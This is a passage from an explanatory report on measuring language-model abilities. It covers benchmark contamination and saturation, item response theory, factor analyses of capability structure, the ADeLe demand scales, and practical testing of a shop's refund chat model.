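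However, benchmarks can separate skills when researchers design them to. A model could ace a refusal test by declining everything, so researchers created tests of over-refusal, in which a model wrongly declines harmless requests. Models that score well on one kind of test tend to score badly on the other, as the researchers intended.

Desai and colleagues acknowledge that they did not adjust for a model's overall strength. If newer models beat older ones at everything, reasoning and knowledge benchmarks will rank them in the same order even if the two skills are separate.

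### Contamination and saturation

Estimating a model's ability from a benchmark score also requires that the questions be new to the model. Contamination, which occurs when benchmark data get into a model's training data, is hard to prevent because language models learn from enormous amounts of internet text, including benchmarks that people have posted. If a model can solve 60% of a benchmark's questions and has memorised the answers to a random fifth of the benchmark, it will score 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.6, or 68%.

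An evaluator can't tell from the score alone whether a model has memorised the test questions, but can reword them and see whether the score drops. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) cites studies in which paraphrasing a question or changing the names in an arithmetic problem shifted results drastically. But a drop doesn't prove memorisation, because the model may just be sensitive to wording, even in questions it has never seen.

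About four in ten of the benchmarks in Bean's review took questions from earlier ones, which makes contamination more likely. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI found both flawed questions and contamination in SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair. Some of the test's checks rejected working solutions, and scores increasingly reflected whether a model had been trained on the same code repositories.

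A benchmark becomes saturated when the best models' scores are so close that it can no longer tell them apart. To measure this on 60 benchmarks, Akhtar and her co-authors divided the gap between the best and fifth-best scores by the standard error of that gap. They then converted this ratio, R, into an index,

S = exp(−R²),

which approaches 1 as the gap disappears. On 29 of the 60 benchmarks, the index was at least 0.7, which they classed as high or very high saturation.

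That count depends heavily on how the researchers calculated the standard error. They used the square root of the number of questions so that the largest benchmarks would not dominate. Suppose the best model gets 90% of 1,000 questions right and the fifth-best gets 88%. Their method treats this as a test of about 32 questions, which gives a standard error of 7.9 points and an index of 0.94. With all 1,000 questions, the standard error would be 1.4 points and the index 0.13, which counts as low saturation. When the researchers tried the full number, only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same saturation band out of five, although the order from least to most saturated barely changed. "Nearly half" is therefore a rough figure, and the comparisons between benchmarks are more trustworthy.

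Older benchmarks and those with fewer questions tended to be more saturated. Keeping the test questions private made no visible difference, but only four of the 60 benchmarks had private questions, too few to tell whether it helps. Akhtar and colleagues also stress that saturation isn't always bad, since it may mean that models have mastered the task. A saturated benchmark still can't help a buyer choose between the leading models.

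### Item response theory

An average treats every question as equally informative about a model. Item response theory, which psychologists developed for human exams, instead estimates how hard and how informative each question is. Its usual formula is

P = 1/(1 + exp(−a(θ − b))).

P is the probability that a model with ability θ answers a question correctly. The question has difficulty b and discrimination a, meaning how sharply it separates stronger models from weaker ones. Ability and difficulty share a scale, so a model has a 50% chance of answering correctly when the question's difficulty equals its ability.

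For example, a model with θ = 1 might answer two questions with discrimination a = 1.5. For an easy question with b = 0, the exponent is −1.5 × (1 − 0) = −1.5. Since exp(−1.5) is about 0.22, P is 1/1.22, or 82%. For a hard question with b = 2, the exponent is +1.5, exp(1.5) is about 4.48, and P is 1/5.48, or 18%. If the discrimination were only 0.5, the chances would be 62% and 38%, so we would learn less about the model from a right or wrong answer.

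Evaluators see only a model's answers and have to infer its ability from them. Suppose a model gets the easy question right and the hard one wrong. If its ability were 1, the chance of this pattern would be 0.82 × 0.82, or 67%. If its ability were 0, the chance would be 0.50 × 0.95, or 48%, and an ability of 2 gives the same figure. The best estimate is therefore 1. Software does the same calculation for many models and questions at once, estimating the questions' difficulties and discriminations along with the models' abilities.

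This lets an evaluator compare models that answered different questions, and it reduces the number of questions needed. It also changes what "capable" means, because two models with the same accuracy can get different ability estimates if one of them missed the more discriminating questions, as Jo and Wilson explain. Either measure is acceptable, but readers need to know which one the evaluator used.

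The formula assumes that a model succeeds less often as questions get harder. Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) observe in *On the Measure of a Model* that two models can have the same average score even if one fails only on trivial tasks and the other only on the hardest. Item response theory with a single ability can't describe a model that solves tax problems but miscounts the days since a purchase. It will give that model a middling ability estimate that is misleading for both easy and hard questions.

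Dhar and colleagues would rather drop the idea of a hidden "intelligence" and measure how well a model performs across a broad range of tasks. This avoids a doubtful assumption, but evaluators must again decide which tasks to include and how much each one counts.

Jo and Wilson raise a different problem. The theory treats whatever ability and difficulty do not explain as random error, but language models also make systematic errors that depend on a question's phrasing, the settings and the surrounding text. A benchmark usually contains each question in only one wording, so a model that handles that style of wording badly will seem less able than it is. Adding more questions in the same style won't correct the estimate.

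Evaluators can also estimate several abilities at once, which gives an ability profile. *Beyond Scores* (Zhang, Gong and colleagues, 2026) did this for 41 models, covering 35 mathematical abilities, including knowledge of algebra and multi-step problem solving. A language model labelled each question with the abilities it requires, and experts checked samples of the labels. The researchers then estimated each model's profile from its right and wrong answers.

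The profiles predicted answers to new questions well, with areas under the curve of 0.80 to 0.89 within a benchmark and 0.77 to 0.86 across benchmarks. Estimates were weak for abilities that had fewer than ten questions. Of the 19 abilities with enough questions in all three benchmarks, 14 had at least moderately similar estimates from one benchmark to another. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that there are 35 separate abilities. If some models were simply better at mathematics than others, all their ability estimates would rise and fall together, and they would agree across benchmarks too. (ADeLe, another method for building profiles, rates each task by how much of each ability it demands.)

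### Factor analysis and the general factor

Factor analysis is a way to find out how many abilities a set of scores reflects. It starts from a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. If models that do well on one benchmark also tend to do well on another, the two columns are correlated. Factor analysis looks for a few unobserved quantities, called factors, that would account for these correlations.

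A benchmark's loading is the strength of its link to a factor. When there is only one factor, the correlation between two benchmarks should equal the product of their loadings, so benchmarks with loadings of 0.9 and 0.8 should have a correlation of 0.72. If two coding benchmarks with those loadings have a correlation of 0.90 instead, they share something beyond the general factor, and the analyst may add a coding factor. Researchers name the factors themselves, based on which benchmarks load on each one.

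In the largest of the early studies, *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, Ilić and Gignac (2023) analysed the scores of 591 models on 12 tests. Every pair of tests was positively correlated. The average correlation was 0.73, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 for people who take a variety of mental tests. A dominant general factor accounted for 66% of the differences in scores, compared with 40% to 50% for people. Ilić and Gignac had also expected four narrower factors, for reasoning, mathematics, reading and specialist knowledge, but found only one, which combined knowledge and reading.

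Some of this strength may come from the tests. Most were parts of a single battery of exam questions, and none covered spatial ability, which broad human tests include. Ilić and Gignac also removed questions that models with higher overall scores were no more likely to answer correctly. This is normal when building a test, but it makes it harder to find skills that vary independently of the others.

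Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) reached a different conclusion in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, which analysed the scores of 29 models on 27 HELM tasks. They found three factors that together explained 82% of the differences in scores, and interpreted them as comprehension, reasoning and language modelling (predicting the next word). The correlations between the factors were only 0.22 to 0.51. But 29 models is a small sample, and the solution fitted the data poorly by the usual measures, as the researchers acknowledged.

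The number of factors also depends on the rule for when to stop adding them. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, notes that Maimon and colleagues found eight factors in the scores of 60 models on 44 benchmarks, using Kaiser's rule and a target for the total variation explained. Kaiser's rule keeps any factor that accounts for more variation than one average benchmark. With 44 benchmarks, that is just over 2% of the total variation, compared with more than 8% with 12 benchmarks. Some of the disagreement over whether there is one factor or eight therefore comes from the method and the number of benchmarks.

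Kearns questions what the general factor represents. Larger models do better at almost everything, so all skills will rise together in a study that mixes small and large models. Similarly, in a study of children aged five to fifteen, reading and arithmetic would be strongly correlated because older children are better at both, and the "general factor" would largely be age.

Kearns ran an ordinary factor analysis on data from a public leaderboard and found a single factor that explained 72% of the shared variation and correlated with model size. After he adjusted every score for size, the average correlation between tests fell from 0.64 to 0.48, so size explains a good part of the general factor but not all of it. Kearns also built a model in which size affects abilities and abilities affect scores, allowing for measurement error. It fitted the data better than the ordinary factor models he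 tried, and it predicted scores on held-out benchmarks better than a rival method based on size and performance trends.

### One dominant factor and better predictions from several

Zhu tested both sides of this dispute on the same data, using scores from Artificial Analysis's public leaderboard on 6 July 2026. Zhu fixed four hypotheses and their pass marks before analysing the scores. The data covered twelve benchmarks and 421 model configurations, each a model at one reasoning or effort setting. Four benchmarks were "economic" ones that imitate paid or multi-step work, such as GDPval, which tests professional tasks. The other eight covered academic knowledge, scientific coding, long documents and following instructions. Only 96 configurations had scores on all twelve benchmarks, and all the main tests used those 96.

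For the structural test, Zhu looked for separate factors using parallel analysis, which keeps a factor only if it is larger than the corresponding factor in random data of the same shape. The factor sizes add up to 12, the number of benchmarks. The first factor's size was 9.53, or 79% of the total, far above the random-data threshold of 1.79. The second's was 0.91, below its threshold of 1.57. By this rule there was only one factor, so the economic benchmarks did not form their own. When Zhu extracted three factors anyway, the first accounted for 74.5% of the variation that the benchmarks shared.

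That factor was closely related to release date, which alone accounted for about half of the differences between models on it. Adjusting every benchmark for release date reduced the first factor's share from 74.5% to 59.6%. This fall of 14.9 points was just short of the 15-point threshold Zhu had set in advance, and its 95% interval ran from a rise of 5.3 points to a fall of 32.7. The data support a dominant factor but not a precise estimate of its share, which rose to 90.2% when Zhu kept only one configuration of each model, leaving 89.

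In the predictive test, Zhu hid one economic benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the other eleven. One method used only each model's average score on those eleven. The other used three factors, which Zhu re-estimated each time without the hidden benchmark or the models whose scores were to be predicted.

| Predictor | Share of variation in the economic scores explained | Typical error, in standard deviations |
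|---|---|---|
| Average of the other benchmarks | 77% | 0.474 |
| Three factors | 81% | 0.433 |

Using three factors reduced the mean squared error by 0.037 (95% interval 0.019 to 0.055), a small gain but unlikely to be due to chance. Predictions clearly improved for three of the four economic benchmarks, and the result for the fourth was inconclusive. Using three factors also improved predictions for seven of the eight other benchmarks.

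These results came from linear methods, which predict a score as a weighted sum. With tree-based methods, which repeatedly split the models into groups, the average predicted scores better than the three factors did. Zhu gives the tree-based results less weight because those methods were less accurate on the economic benchmarks overall, but the advantage of using several factors still depends on the prediction method.

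The two tests can give different results because they have different thresholds. A second dimension counts as a factor only if it accounts for more shared variation than chance would produce in a table of 96 rows, which here meant about 13% of the total. But it only has to add some information that the average lacks to improve predictions. Similarly, overall body size predicts most of a person's measurements, but a tailor will still cut better trousers if they also know whether the customer has long legs.

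Zhu concludes that a single index captures most of the differences between models, but that leaderboards have good reason to report the benchmarks separately. The study doesn't show that the four economic benchmarks measure something the others miss. When Zhu hid one of them, the other three were still used as predictors, and a stricter test would have hidden all four.

Zeng and Papailiopoulos found a similar pattern on a wider range of benchmarks. They collected 2,604 published scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks, hid some of the scores and tried to recover them. Two factors recovered the hidden scores best. The first ranked models by overall strength, and the second separated kinds of work, with coding and long documents towards one end and competition mathematics and web research towards the other.

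With two factors, the typical error was 4.6 points, and scores on five well-chosen benchmarks predicted the rest to within about four points. That is accurate enough to tell a strong model from a weak one, but not to choose between two leading models a couple of points apart. Zeng and Papailiopoulos caution that a predictable benchmark is still worth running because it can show where a model fails.

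### Skills within a single model

All these correlations come from comparing models with one another. They show that a model that beats others at arithmetic will probably beat them at translation too, but not that the two skills depend on each other within a model or that improving one will improve the other.

Suppose three models score 40, 60 and 80 on arithmetic and 45, 62 and 81 on translation. The scores are almost perfectly correlated, perhaps only because each developer had more data and computing power than the one before. If a company trains the third model further on translation, its arithmetic score could rise, stay the same or fall. The correlation doesn't show which will happen, because nobody changed one skill and measured the effect on the other.

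In Burnell's data, models given extra training to follow instructions tended to be better at reasoning (a correlation of 0.44) but worse at predicting the next word (−0.50). Burnell and colleagues concluded that a change that improves one ability might impair another. But they compared different models, which also differed in other ways. A direct test would score the same model before and after the extra training, using the same prompts and settings.

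The shop faces this problem whenever the developer updates its chat model. The new version might have a higher overall index and higher scores on most benchmarks, yet be more likely to promise refunds that the shop's policy doesn't allow. The shop can check by asking both versions the same refund questions and comparing the answers.

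## Predicting performance on a new task from an ability profile

Suppose a supplier tells the shop that its chat model scores well on reading comprehension, arithmetic and logical reasoning. The shop wants to know whether the model can work out a partial refund when a customer returns one item from a discounted set of three. If nobody has tested that, the shop has to infer the answer from how much of each ability the task demands, whether the model has that much, and how well the model performs when a task needs several abilities at once.

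Benchmark averages are little help in predicting how a model will perform on a new task. For example, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 averaged 79.8% on questions from the AIME mathematics competition. Someone who knew only that figure would have to give the model the same 79.8% chance of answering the easiest question correctly as the hardest.

The most developed attempt to do better is ADeLe ("annotated demand levels"), which Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) present in *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power*. It rates questions and models on the same scales, so a tester can compare what a question demands with what a model can do.

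### How ADeLe rates questions and models

Zhou and colleagues wrote 18 rubrics, each of which rates one demand from 0 (none) to 5+ (very high). Eleven cover general abilities, such as logical reasoning, verbal comprehension and understanding other people's minds. Five cover areas of knowledge, such as the natural sciences. The last two cover features that make a question harder without requiring more ability, namely how unusual it is and how long a competent person would need to answer it. A separate rating gives the chance that a guess would be wrong, which is 75% for a multiple-choice question with four options.

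A level is supposed to mean the same thing on every scale. As a rule of thumb, about one person in ten can answer a question at level 2, one in a hundred at level 3 and one in a thousand at level 4. The researchers have not yet calibrated the scales against real people, and one of their examples fits the rule badly. In the Sally-Anne test, Sally leaves a marble in a basket, Anne moves it while Sally is away, and the test-taker has to say where Sally will look for it. The paper suggests that this might rate 4 for understanding other minds, yet most children can pass it by about age five. Comparisons between scales are therefore less reliable than comparisons along one scale.

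Rating thousands of questions by hand would take too long, so the researchers had a language model, GPT-4o, rate 16,108 questions on all 18 scales, for a total of 289,944 ratings. To check its ratings, five of the researchers rated 50 questions per scale, with three people on each question, and met to settle their larger disagreements. GPT-4o's agreement with their final ratings averaged 0.86 on an index where 0.7 counts as good. The questions came from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks, and 15 models from OpenAI, Meta and DeepSeek answered them.

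Zhou and colleagues then estimated each model's ability on each scale. For knowledge of the natural sciences, they kept only the 3,785 questions on which no other demand was rated higher. They calculated the share that a model got right at each level, fitted a falling S-shaped curve to those shares, and found the level at which the model would succeed half the time. For Meta's Llama-3.1-405B that level was 4.3, so the model should get more than half of the level 3 questions right and fewer than half of those at level 5.

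Ability defined this way doesn't depend on how many hard questions the test contains. Llama-3.1-405B got 62% of those natural-science questions right. If the test had included 500 copies of every level 5 question, the model's average score would have fallen below 40%, but its ability would still have been 4.3. The estimate also uses only the model's own results, whereas estimates from item response theory can change when new models are added to the pool. Estimates above 5 are less certain because the battery has very few questions that hard and the curve has to be extended beyond them.

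### Comparing abilities with demands

In a 2025 preprint of the paper, Zhou and colleagues illustrate the comparison with four made-up abilities. They imagine a model with abilities of (1, 2, 4, 2) and a question with demands of (0, 4, 1, 0). The model has more than enough of the first, third and fourth abilities, but its second ability is 2 and the question demands 4, so they predict that it will fail. Comparing averages would have predicted success, since the model's average ability is 2.25 and the average demand is only 1.25. The comparison also suggests that raising the second ability might turn the failure into a success, while raising the third would not help.

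The same reasoning can explain results that look contradictory. A small DeepSeek model, R1-Distilled-Qwen-14B, scored 90.5% on GSM8K, 61.8% on the easy part of the OlymMATH benchmark, 59.1% on GPQA and 13.3% on the hard part of OlymMATH, although all four supposedly test reasoning. The model's ability was 4.5 for quantitative reasoning and 4.3 for logical reasoning. A typical GSM8K question requires only 2 and 1 respectively, while questions in the hard part of OlymMATH require around 4 and sometimes 5. GPQA requires less reasoning than the easy part of OlymMATH, but the model scored lower on it because it requires a lot of scientific knowledge.

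To make forecasts, the researchers trained a separate predictor for each model using a random forest, which averages the results of many decision trees. The predictor learns from the model's results on some questions, then uses the demand ratings of another question to estimate the chance that the model will get it right. It does not use the model's ability profile.

They compared it with two predictors that work from the wording of the question. One was a random forest that used word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meanings of words. The other was a small Llama model fine-tuned to predict success. They also tried the demand-based predictor with only three ratings, for how unusual, long and guessable a question is. The table gives each predictor's AUC, here the chance that a question the model got right received a higher forecast than one it got wrong. The figures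 are averages over the 15 models, with more weight on the more accurate ones.

| Predictor | Familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| All demand ratings | 0.839 | 0.810 | 0.747 |
| Fine-tuned Llama | 0.840 | 0.788 | 0.692 |
| Word embeddings | 0.805 | 0.740 | 0.480 |
| Unusualness, length and guessability only | 0.742 | 0.701 | 0.644 |

On familiar tasks, a random forest using the demand ratings predicted performance no better than the fine-tuned model, although the forest took four seconds to train and the fine-tuned model took 300 hours. The ratings were more useful when the researchers withheld a whole task or benchmark from training. On new benchmarks, a predictor using word embeddings did slightly worse than chance, presumably because it had learned which topics a model was good at in the old benchmarks and the new ones covered other topics.

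The forecasts were also well calibrated. On average, the predicted chance of success differed from the actual success rate by about one percentage point on familiar tasks and four on new benchmarks. The shop could therefore send a clerk any question with a forecast below, say, 80%.

Microsoft's research summary, *ADeLe*, reports that the method predicts performance with about 88% accuracy for models such as GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B, even on unfamiliar tasks. That figure seems to be the AUC on familiar tasks, which was 0.882 for GPT-4o and 0.870 for Llama-3.1-405B. AUC is not the percentage of forecasts that were right. On new benchmarks, the two models' AUCs were 0.826 and 0.818. OpenAI's o1, the most accurate model in the study, was harder to predict, with an AUC of 0.853 on familiar tasks and 0.710 on new benchmarks. Zhou and colleagues put this down partly to a shortage of questions hard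 enough to make the best models fail. Models have since become much stronger, so the battery will need harder questions to be useful for them.

In the last row of the table, three ratings that have little to do with ability achieved a good part of the full predictor's success, which means that models owe part of their benchmark scores to having seen similar questions before or to guessing well. But the ability and knowledge ratings alone did nearly as well as the full set, reaching 0.827 on familiar tasks and 0.731 on new benchmarks.

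### What ADeLe did not test

All the questions were in English text and had short answers that were clearly right or wrong. The researchers left out tasks that called for long passages or had several valid answers, because these are hard to grade automatically. They also removed about a quarter of the sampled questions, mostly because GPT-4o had flagged them as flawed or because two grading models had graded an answer differently. Zhou and colleagues argue that a question that is hard to grade isn't necessarily easier or harder to solve. Still, the study excluded questions like the customer's about worn boots, which has many good answers.

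Each model answered isolated questions, so the battery did not test how it handles follow-up questions, a user who misreads its reply, or facts that are supplied later. The battery also contains little that resembles an agent's work, such as looking something up, acting on the result and noticing when something has gone wrong. The researchers say that others could add scales for such work, but that automatic graders might have to improve first.

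### Predicting many scores from a few answers

In *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks*, Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues (2026) studied how little testing a new model needs. They collected 65 models' answers to 109,564 questions from 163 tasks, then repeatedly split the models at random into 55 with full results available and 10 treated as new. They used each new model's answers to 16 questions to predict its average score on 112 tasks it had not attempted. The predictions were off by less than seven percentage points on average, and by less than six after 128 questions.

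Sixteen questions go a long way because the method chooses each one in light of the previous answers. It uses a version of item response theory with one general ability and several narrower ones. In the simplest version of the theory, with a single ability, the information a question provides is

a² × p × (1 − p),

where a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones and p is the model's chance of getting it right. If p is 0.5, the product p(1 − p) is 0.25, but if p is 0.95 it is only 0.0475. A question that could go either way is therefore about five times as informative as one the model will almost certainly get right. With several abilities, the method picks the question that should most reduce the uncertainty in its predictions for the target tasks. When Krumdick and colleagues also took account of how much text each question requires a model to read and write, they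 reached the same accuracy with 22,000 tokens (pieces of words) instead of 141,000. Their main analysis left out reasoning models, though a preliminary check suggested that the method works for them too.

BenchPress, the method that Zeng and Papailiopoulos built on their table of published scores, predicts a missing benchmark score without needing a model's individual answers. It starts from the overall average, adjusts it for how strong the model is and how hard the benchmark is, and then makes a correction for the kind of work the model is relatively good at. Suppose the overall average is 60, the model usually scores 10 points above average, and scores on the benchmark are usually 15 points below average. The first estimate is 60 + 10 − 15, or 55. If it is a coding benchmark and the model is better at coding than its overall strength would suggest, the correction might raise the estimate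 to 58. (BenchPress does these sums on a stretched scale, so that it can treat scores near 0 and 100 sensibly.)

Zeng and Papailiopoulos also tested BenchPress on 27 newly released models, using only data from before each model's release and five of that model's own scores. The median error was 4.8 points, but a few errors were much larger. BenchPress usually ranked two models correctly on a benchmark when their scores differed by more than about five points.

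These methods predict how a new model will do on a task that many other models have already attempted, whereas the shop needs a prediction for a new task. Krumdick and colleagues' method requires the difficulty of the questions in the 112 target tasks, which it estimates from the other 55 models. BenchPress requires other models' scores on the same benchmark. If no model has handled the shop's partial refunds, neither method can make a forecast, but ADeLe can, because GPT-4o or another model can rate the demands of a refund request that nobody has used as a test.

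### Whether predicting benchmarks shows anything about jobs

Predictive validity is how well a test result predicts performance on something outside the test. Krumdick and colleagues judge ability tests by this standard because, they argue, such tests have no other clear measure of success. An evaluator can check the scores from a single-task test against the behaviour they are meant to measure, for example by seeing whether a model that does well on a software-repair benchmark also writes fixes that work in practice. An ability score does not correspond to any particular behaviour, so the evaluator has to check what it can predict.

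So far, ability profiles have mostly predicted scores on other benchmarks. This has some value, because the benchmarks in ADeLe range from chemistry to law-school entrance exams and date calculations, and a predictor that works on a benchmark it has never seen must have learned something fairly general. Some benchmarks also resemble paid work. SWE-Lancer, for example, consists of freelance programming jobs, and its score is among those most closely tied to overall strength in BenchPress, although that finding relies partly on missing scores that BenchPress filled in. Zhu could also predict scores on imitations of professional work quite well from the other scores on a leaderboard.

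But benchmarks, unlike jobs, usually supply all the relevant information at the start and have a scoring rule that a computer can apply. Desai and her co-authors found that a shared scoring format can matter more than a shared skill, so some of the success in predicting one benchmark from another may come from these common features. The same doubt applies to leaderboards for agents.

The shop could test the inference on 500 past refund requests. A language model would rate the demands of each request, and a trained predictor would use those ratings to forecast which ones the chat model will get right. The shop would then run the chat model and compare its results with the forecasts. If the forecasts were accurate, the shop could trust them for the next kind of request. If they weren't, it would still have 500 results from its own job.

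### Ten skills at 90% each

Even if we know exactly how well a model performs each skill, we can still be very uncertain whether it will complete the whole task. Suppose processing a refund requires ten skills, such as reading the email, finding the purchase date and applying the discount rule, and the model succeeds at each in 90% of cases. A failure in any of them spoils the refund. If the failures are independent, the chance of a correct refund is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%.

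Nothing in the ten scores shows that the failures are independent, however. Imagine 100 refund requests, with each skill failing on ten of them. If all ten skills fail on the same ten requests, the other 90 refunds will be right. If each skill fails on a different ten, every request has one failure and no refund will be right. The joint success rate could therefore be anywhere from 0% to 90%. In general, if skill i succeeds with probability pᵢ, then

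max(0, 1 − Σ(1 − pᵢ)) ≤ P(all succeed) ≤ min pᵢ.

The left side adds up all the failure rates, as if no two failures ever fell on the same case. The right side is the success rate of the weakest skill, because the whole job can't succeed more often than that. The range shrinks quickly as the skills improve:

| Success rate of each of the ten skills | Lowest joint success | Joint success if independent | Highest joint success |
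|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0% | 35% | 90% |
| 99% | 90% | 90.4% | 99% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 99.0% | 99.9% |

Separate scores are thus quite informative about a job when every skill is nearly perfect, but almost useless when each one fails one time in ten. Failures probably overlap, because a long and confusing email makes several mistakes more likely. That would put the joint success rate above 35%, but the shop can't tell how far above without running the whole job. The calculation also assumes that the 90% rates hold for the shop's own requests, which a benchmark score doesn't guarantee.

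ADeLe partly avoids this problem because its predictor is trained on whole questions, each of which combines several demands. The training data therefore include how often a model succeeds when a question requires, for example, both level 3 logic and level 4 knowledge. But six levels on 18 scales allow about 100 trillion combinations, and the battery's 16,108 questions can cover only a tiny fraction of them. The scale for length also deals with a simple case of the problem. A question that is marked right only if all ten of its easy additions are correct is much harder than a single addition, although it requires no more mathematical ability. Zhou and colleagues warn that benchmarks made harder in this way can make a model look less able than it is. For the shop, a model that gets one sum in ten wrong is a problem whatever the cause.

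### Experiments on combining skills

*Skill-Mix* (2023), an early experiment by Yu, Kaur and colleagues, directly tested whether models could combine skills. The researchers randomly picked a few language skills, such as using a metaphor, from a list and asked a model to write a short text on a given topic that showed all of them. A list of 100 skills contains about 75 million different sets of five, so most sets are unlikely to have appeared together in the training data. GPT-4 did reasonably well with five skills, which the researchers took as a sign that it was doing more than repeating text from its training data. They also found large differences between models that popular leaderboards had not shown.

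Zhao, Kaur and colleagues followed this up in *Can Models Learn Skill Composition from Examples?* (2024). They fine-tuned smaller models on texts that combined two or three skills, and the models became better at combining four or five. Combining skills therefore seems to be a separate skill that a model can learn, and scores on the individual skills would not show whether it has. Both experiments used short texts in which the skills appear side by side. In a refund task, by contrast, the model needs the right purchase date before it can apply the return period, so an early mistake carries over into the later steps.

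The supplement to the ADeLe paper has more recent evidence. Zhou and colleagues tried to predict success from separate abilities with a formula instead of a trained predictor. For each scale, they converted the gap between the model's ability a and the question's demand d into a chance of success,

1/(1 + exp(−(a − d))),

and then averaged the chances. In the example with abilities of (1, 2, 4, 2) and demands of (0, 4, 1, 0), the gaps are 1, −2, 3 and 2, which give chances of 73%, 12%, 95% and 88%. The ordinary average is 67%. The geometric mean, which low values pull down further, is 52%. Multiplying the four chances, as if the failures were independent, gives 7%. A tester with the complete ability profile could thus forecast a probable success or a near-certain failure, depending on the rule.

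The best rule tested lies between the ordinary average and the geometric mean. On familiar tasks, it had an AUC of 0.757 and its forecasts were off by about 11 percentage points on average, compared with 0.839 and one point for the random forest. A simpler trained predictor, which learns how much each demand matters but not how the demands interact, reached an AUC of 0.801. Roughly half of the random forest's gain in AUC over the rule came from learning the importance of each demand, and the rest came from more complicated patterns that only the random forest could learn. Both trained predictors first had to be trained on the model's results on whole questions.

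### Why an exam result says less about a model than about a person

An employer who hires someone with a good mathematics degree doesn't check whether they can count the days in a 30-day return period. The degree exams didn't test that either, but people who can do advanced mathematics can nearly always count days. An exam can be short because many of the abilities it leaves out are correlated with the ones it tests.

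With models, this link is much weaker. In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (*Nature*, 2024), Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues compared the errors of three families of language models on tasks such as addition and anagrams with how difficult people found each question. Larger models with more training in following instructions got more questions right, and they still did better on questions people found easy than on those people found hard. But there was no level of difficulty at which users could rely on the models to make no mistakes. The newer models also often gave a plausible wrong answer where earlier ones had avoided the question.

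Errors on easy questions also appear in the ADeLe results. Zhou and colleagues list several benchmarks with low demands throughout. GPT-4o scored 98.9% on one of them, Date Arithmetic, but only 89.0% on another, TimeQA, which asks when things happened. Some of those errors may come from mistakes in the answer key. GPT-4o is also an old model, and newer ones probably make fewer such errors, but a high score on hard questions still doesn't show that a model makes no errors on easy ones.

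Familiarity with the test questions further weakens the comparison with people. GPT-4o scored 98.3% on questions from the SAT, a US college entrance exam, and the researchers link such near-perfect scores to how common similar questions are in models' training data. A student may also have practised on old papers, but has read far less than a model has been trained on.

Supporters of ability profiles can reply that these problems count against single exam scores, and that profiles exist to deal with them. Several of the researchers who documented the errors on easy questions later developed ADeLe. A profile doesn't assume that a model's abilities rise together as a person's do. If a model is excellent at formal mathematics but poor at finding the relevant date in a long email, its scores on the two scales will differ, and the shop can expect trouble with long emails. The researchers also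 kept scales that barely separated the models of the time, in case later models differed on them.

Predicting from an ability profile deals well with unevenness between abilities, but less well with unevenness within one. An ability of 4 means that a model gets half of the level 4 questions right, and the profile doesn't show which half. On some scales, such as knowledge of the social sciences, success falls only gradually as the demands rise, so a model can still fail questions with low demands. Zhou and colleagues point out in the supplement that two very similar wordings of a question would normally get the same ratings, even if a model answers one correctly and the other wrongly. A predictor that works only from the ratings will give both the same chance of success. If the chat model handles "I bought these on 3 May" but not "I got these the Sunday before last", the shop will find out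 only by testing both.

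## Testing a general-purpose model in one job with its users

The shop's customers never use the developer's language model by itself. The replies they get also depend on the instructions the shop wrote, the refund policy it supplied, the chat window, and what the customers type. Changing any of these can change the outcome, so the shop has in effect built a new system without training a model. Wang and colleagues see a similar problem in law. Once a company has adapted a general-purpose model, a court can't cleanly separate the parts of the resulting system to decide which one caused the harm.

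Testing a model with its users can expose interface problems that benchmark scores for the model alone can't reveal. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025) describes AI Consult, a tool used at Penda Health's clinics in Nairobi. It uses a language model to look for mistakes in clinicians' notes and decisions. In the first version, clinicians had to click a button to get feedback, and uptake reached only about 60% of visits. Penda then rebuilt the tool to check every visit in the background and interrupt only for serious problems.

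Unlike the bare model, the shop's system has one job, so the shop can test it on a sample of real requests, much as it tested its classifier on held-out examples. However, scoring the replies takes more work, and the testing has to continue after launch.

### From a written purpose to a monitored launch

The shop starts by defining the chat model's job in testable terms. For example, the model answers questions about refunds for online orders and passes disputes to a clerk. At least 95% of its replies must be accurate and complete, and fewer than one in 1,000 may promise money the shop doesn't owe. The limit on false promises determines much of the cost of testing, because by the rule of three the shop would need 3,000 conversations without a false promise to show that the model meets it.

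Next, the shop draws a random sample of past requests and leaves the spelling mistakes in. If customers have only ever sent emails, the sample won't quite match chat requests, since people tend to type shorter messages in a chat and add details later. The shop should draw a new sample once it has real chats. It also needs a set of difficult requests, such as one from a customer who insists that a clerk has already promised a refund. It should report the score on these separately, because they don't represent the usual mix.

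Old conversations can test only one reply at a time. If the new model asks for an order number where the clerk asked for a photo, the customer's recorded answer no longer fits. To test whole conversations, the shop needs people, or another language model, to play the customer.

The shop's most experienced refund clerks should write the scoring criteria, because they know which mistakes cause trouble. Many different replies can be good, so the criteria describe what any good reply must do: apply the right rule, give the right deadline, say what to send, and promise nothing beyond the policy. The clerks then score some of the same replies separately and compare results. At Penda, trained physicians with reference examples still often disagreed about whether a visit contained an error, with a kappa (a measure of agreement) of only 0.22 to 0.29.

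Kappa corrects for the agreement that two raters would reach by chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ)/(1 − pₑ),

where pₒ is the share of cases on which they agree and pₑ is the share expected by chance. The correction matters when the shop wants an AI grader, meaning a language model that applies the criteria to thousands of replies. Suppose clerks and an AI grader both score the same 200 replies, with these results:

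| | Grader passes | Grader fails |
|---|---|---|
| Clerks pass | 170 | 10 |
| Clerks fail | 10 | 10 |

They agree on 180 of 200 replies, or 90%. But each passes 90% of the replies, so they would agree on 82% by chance (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Kappa is therefore (0.90 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or 0.44. The grader missed half of the bad replies.

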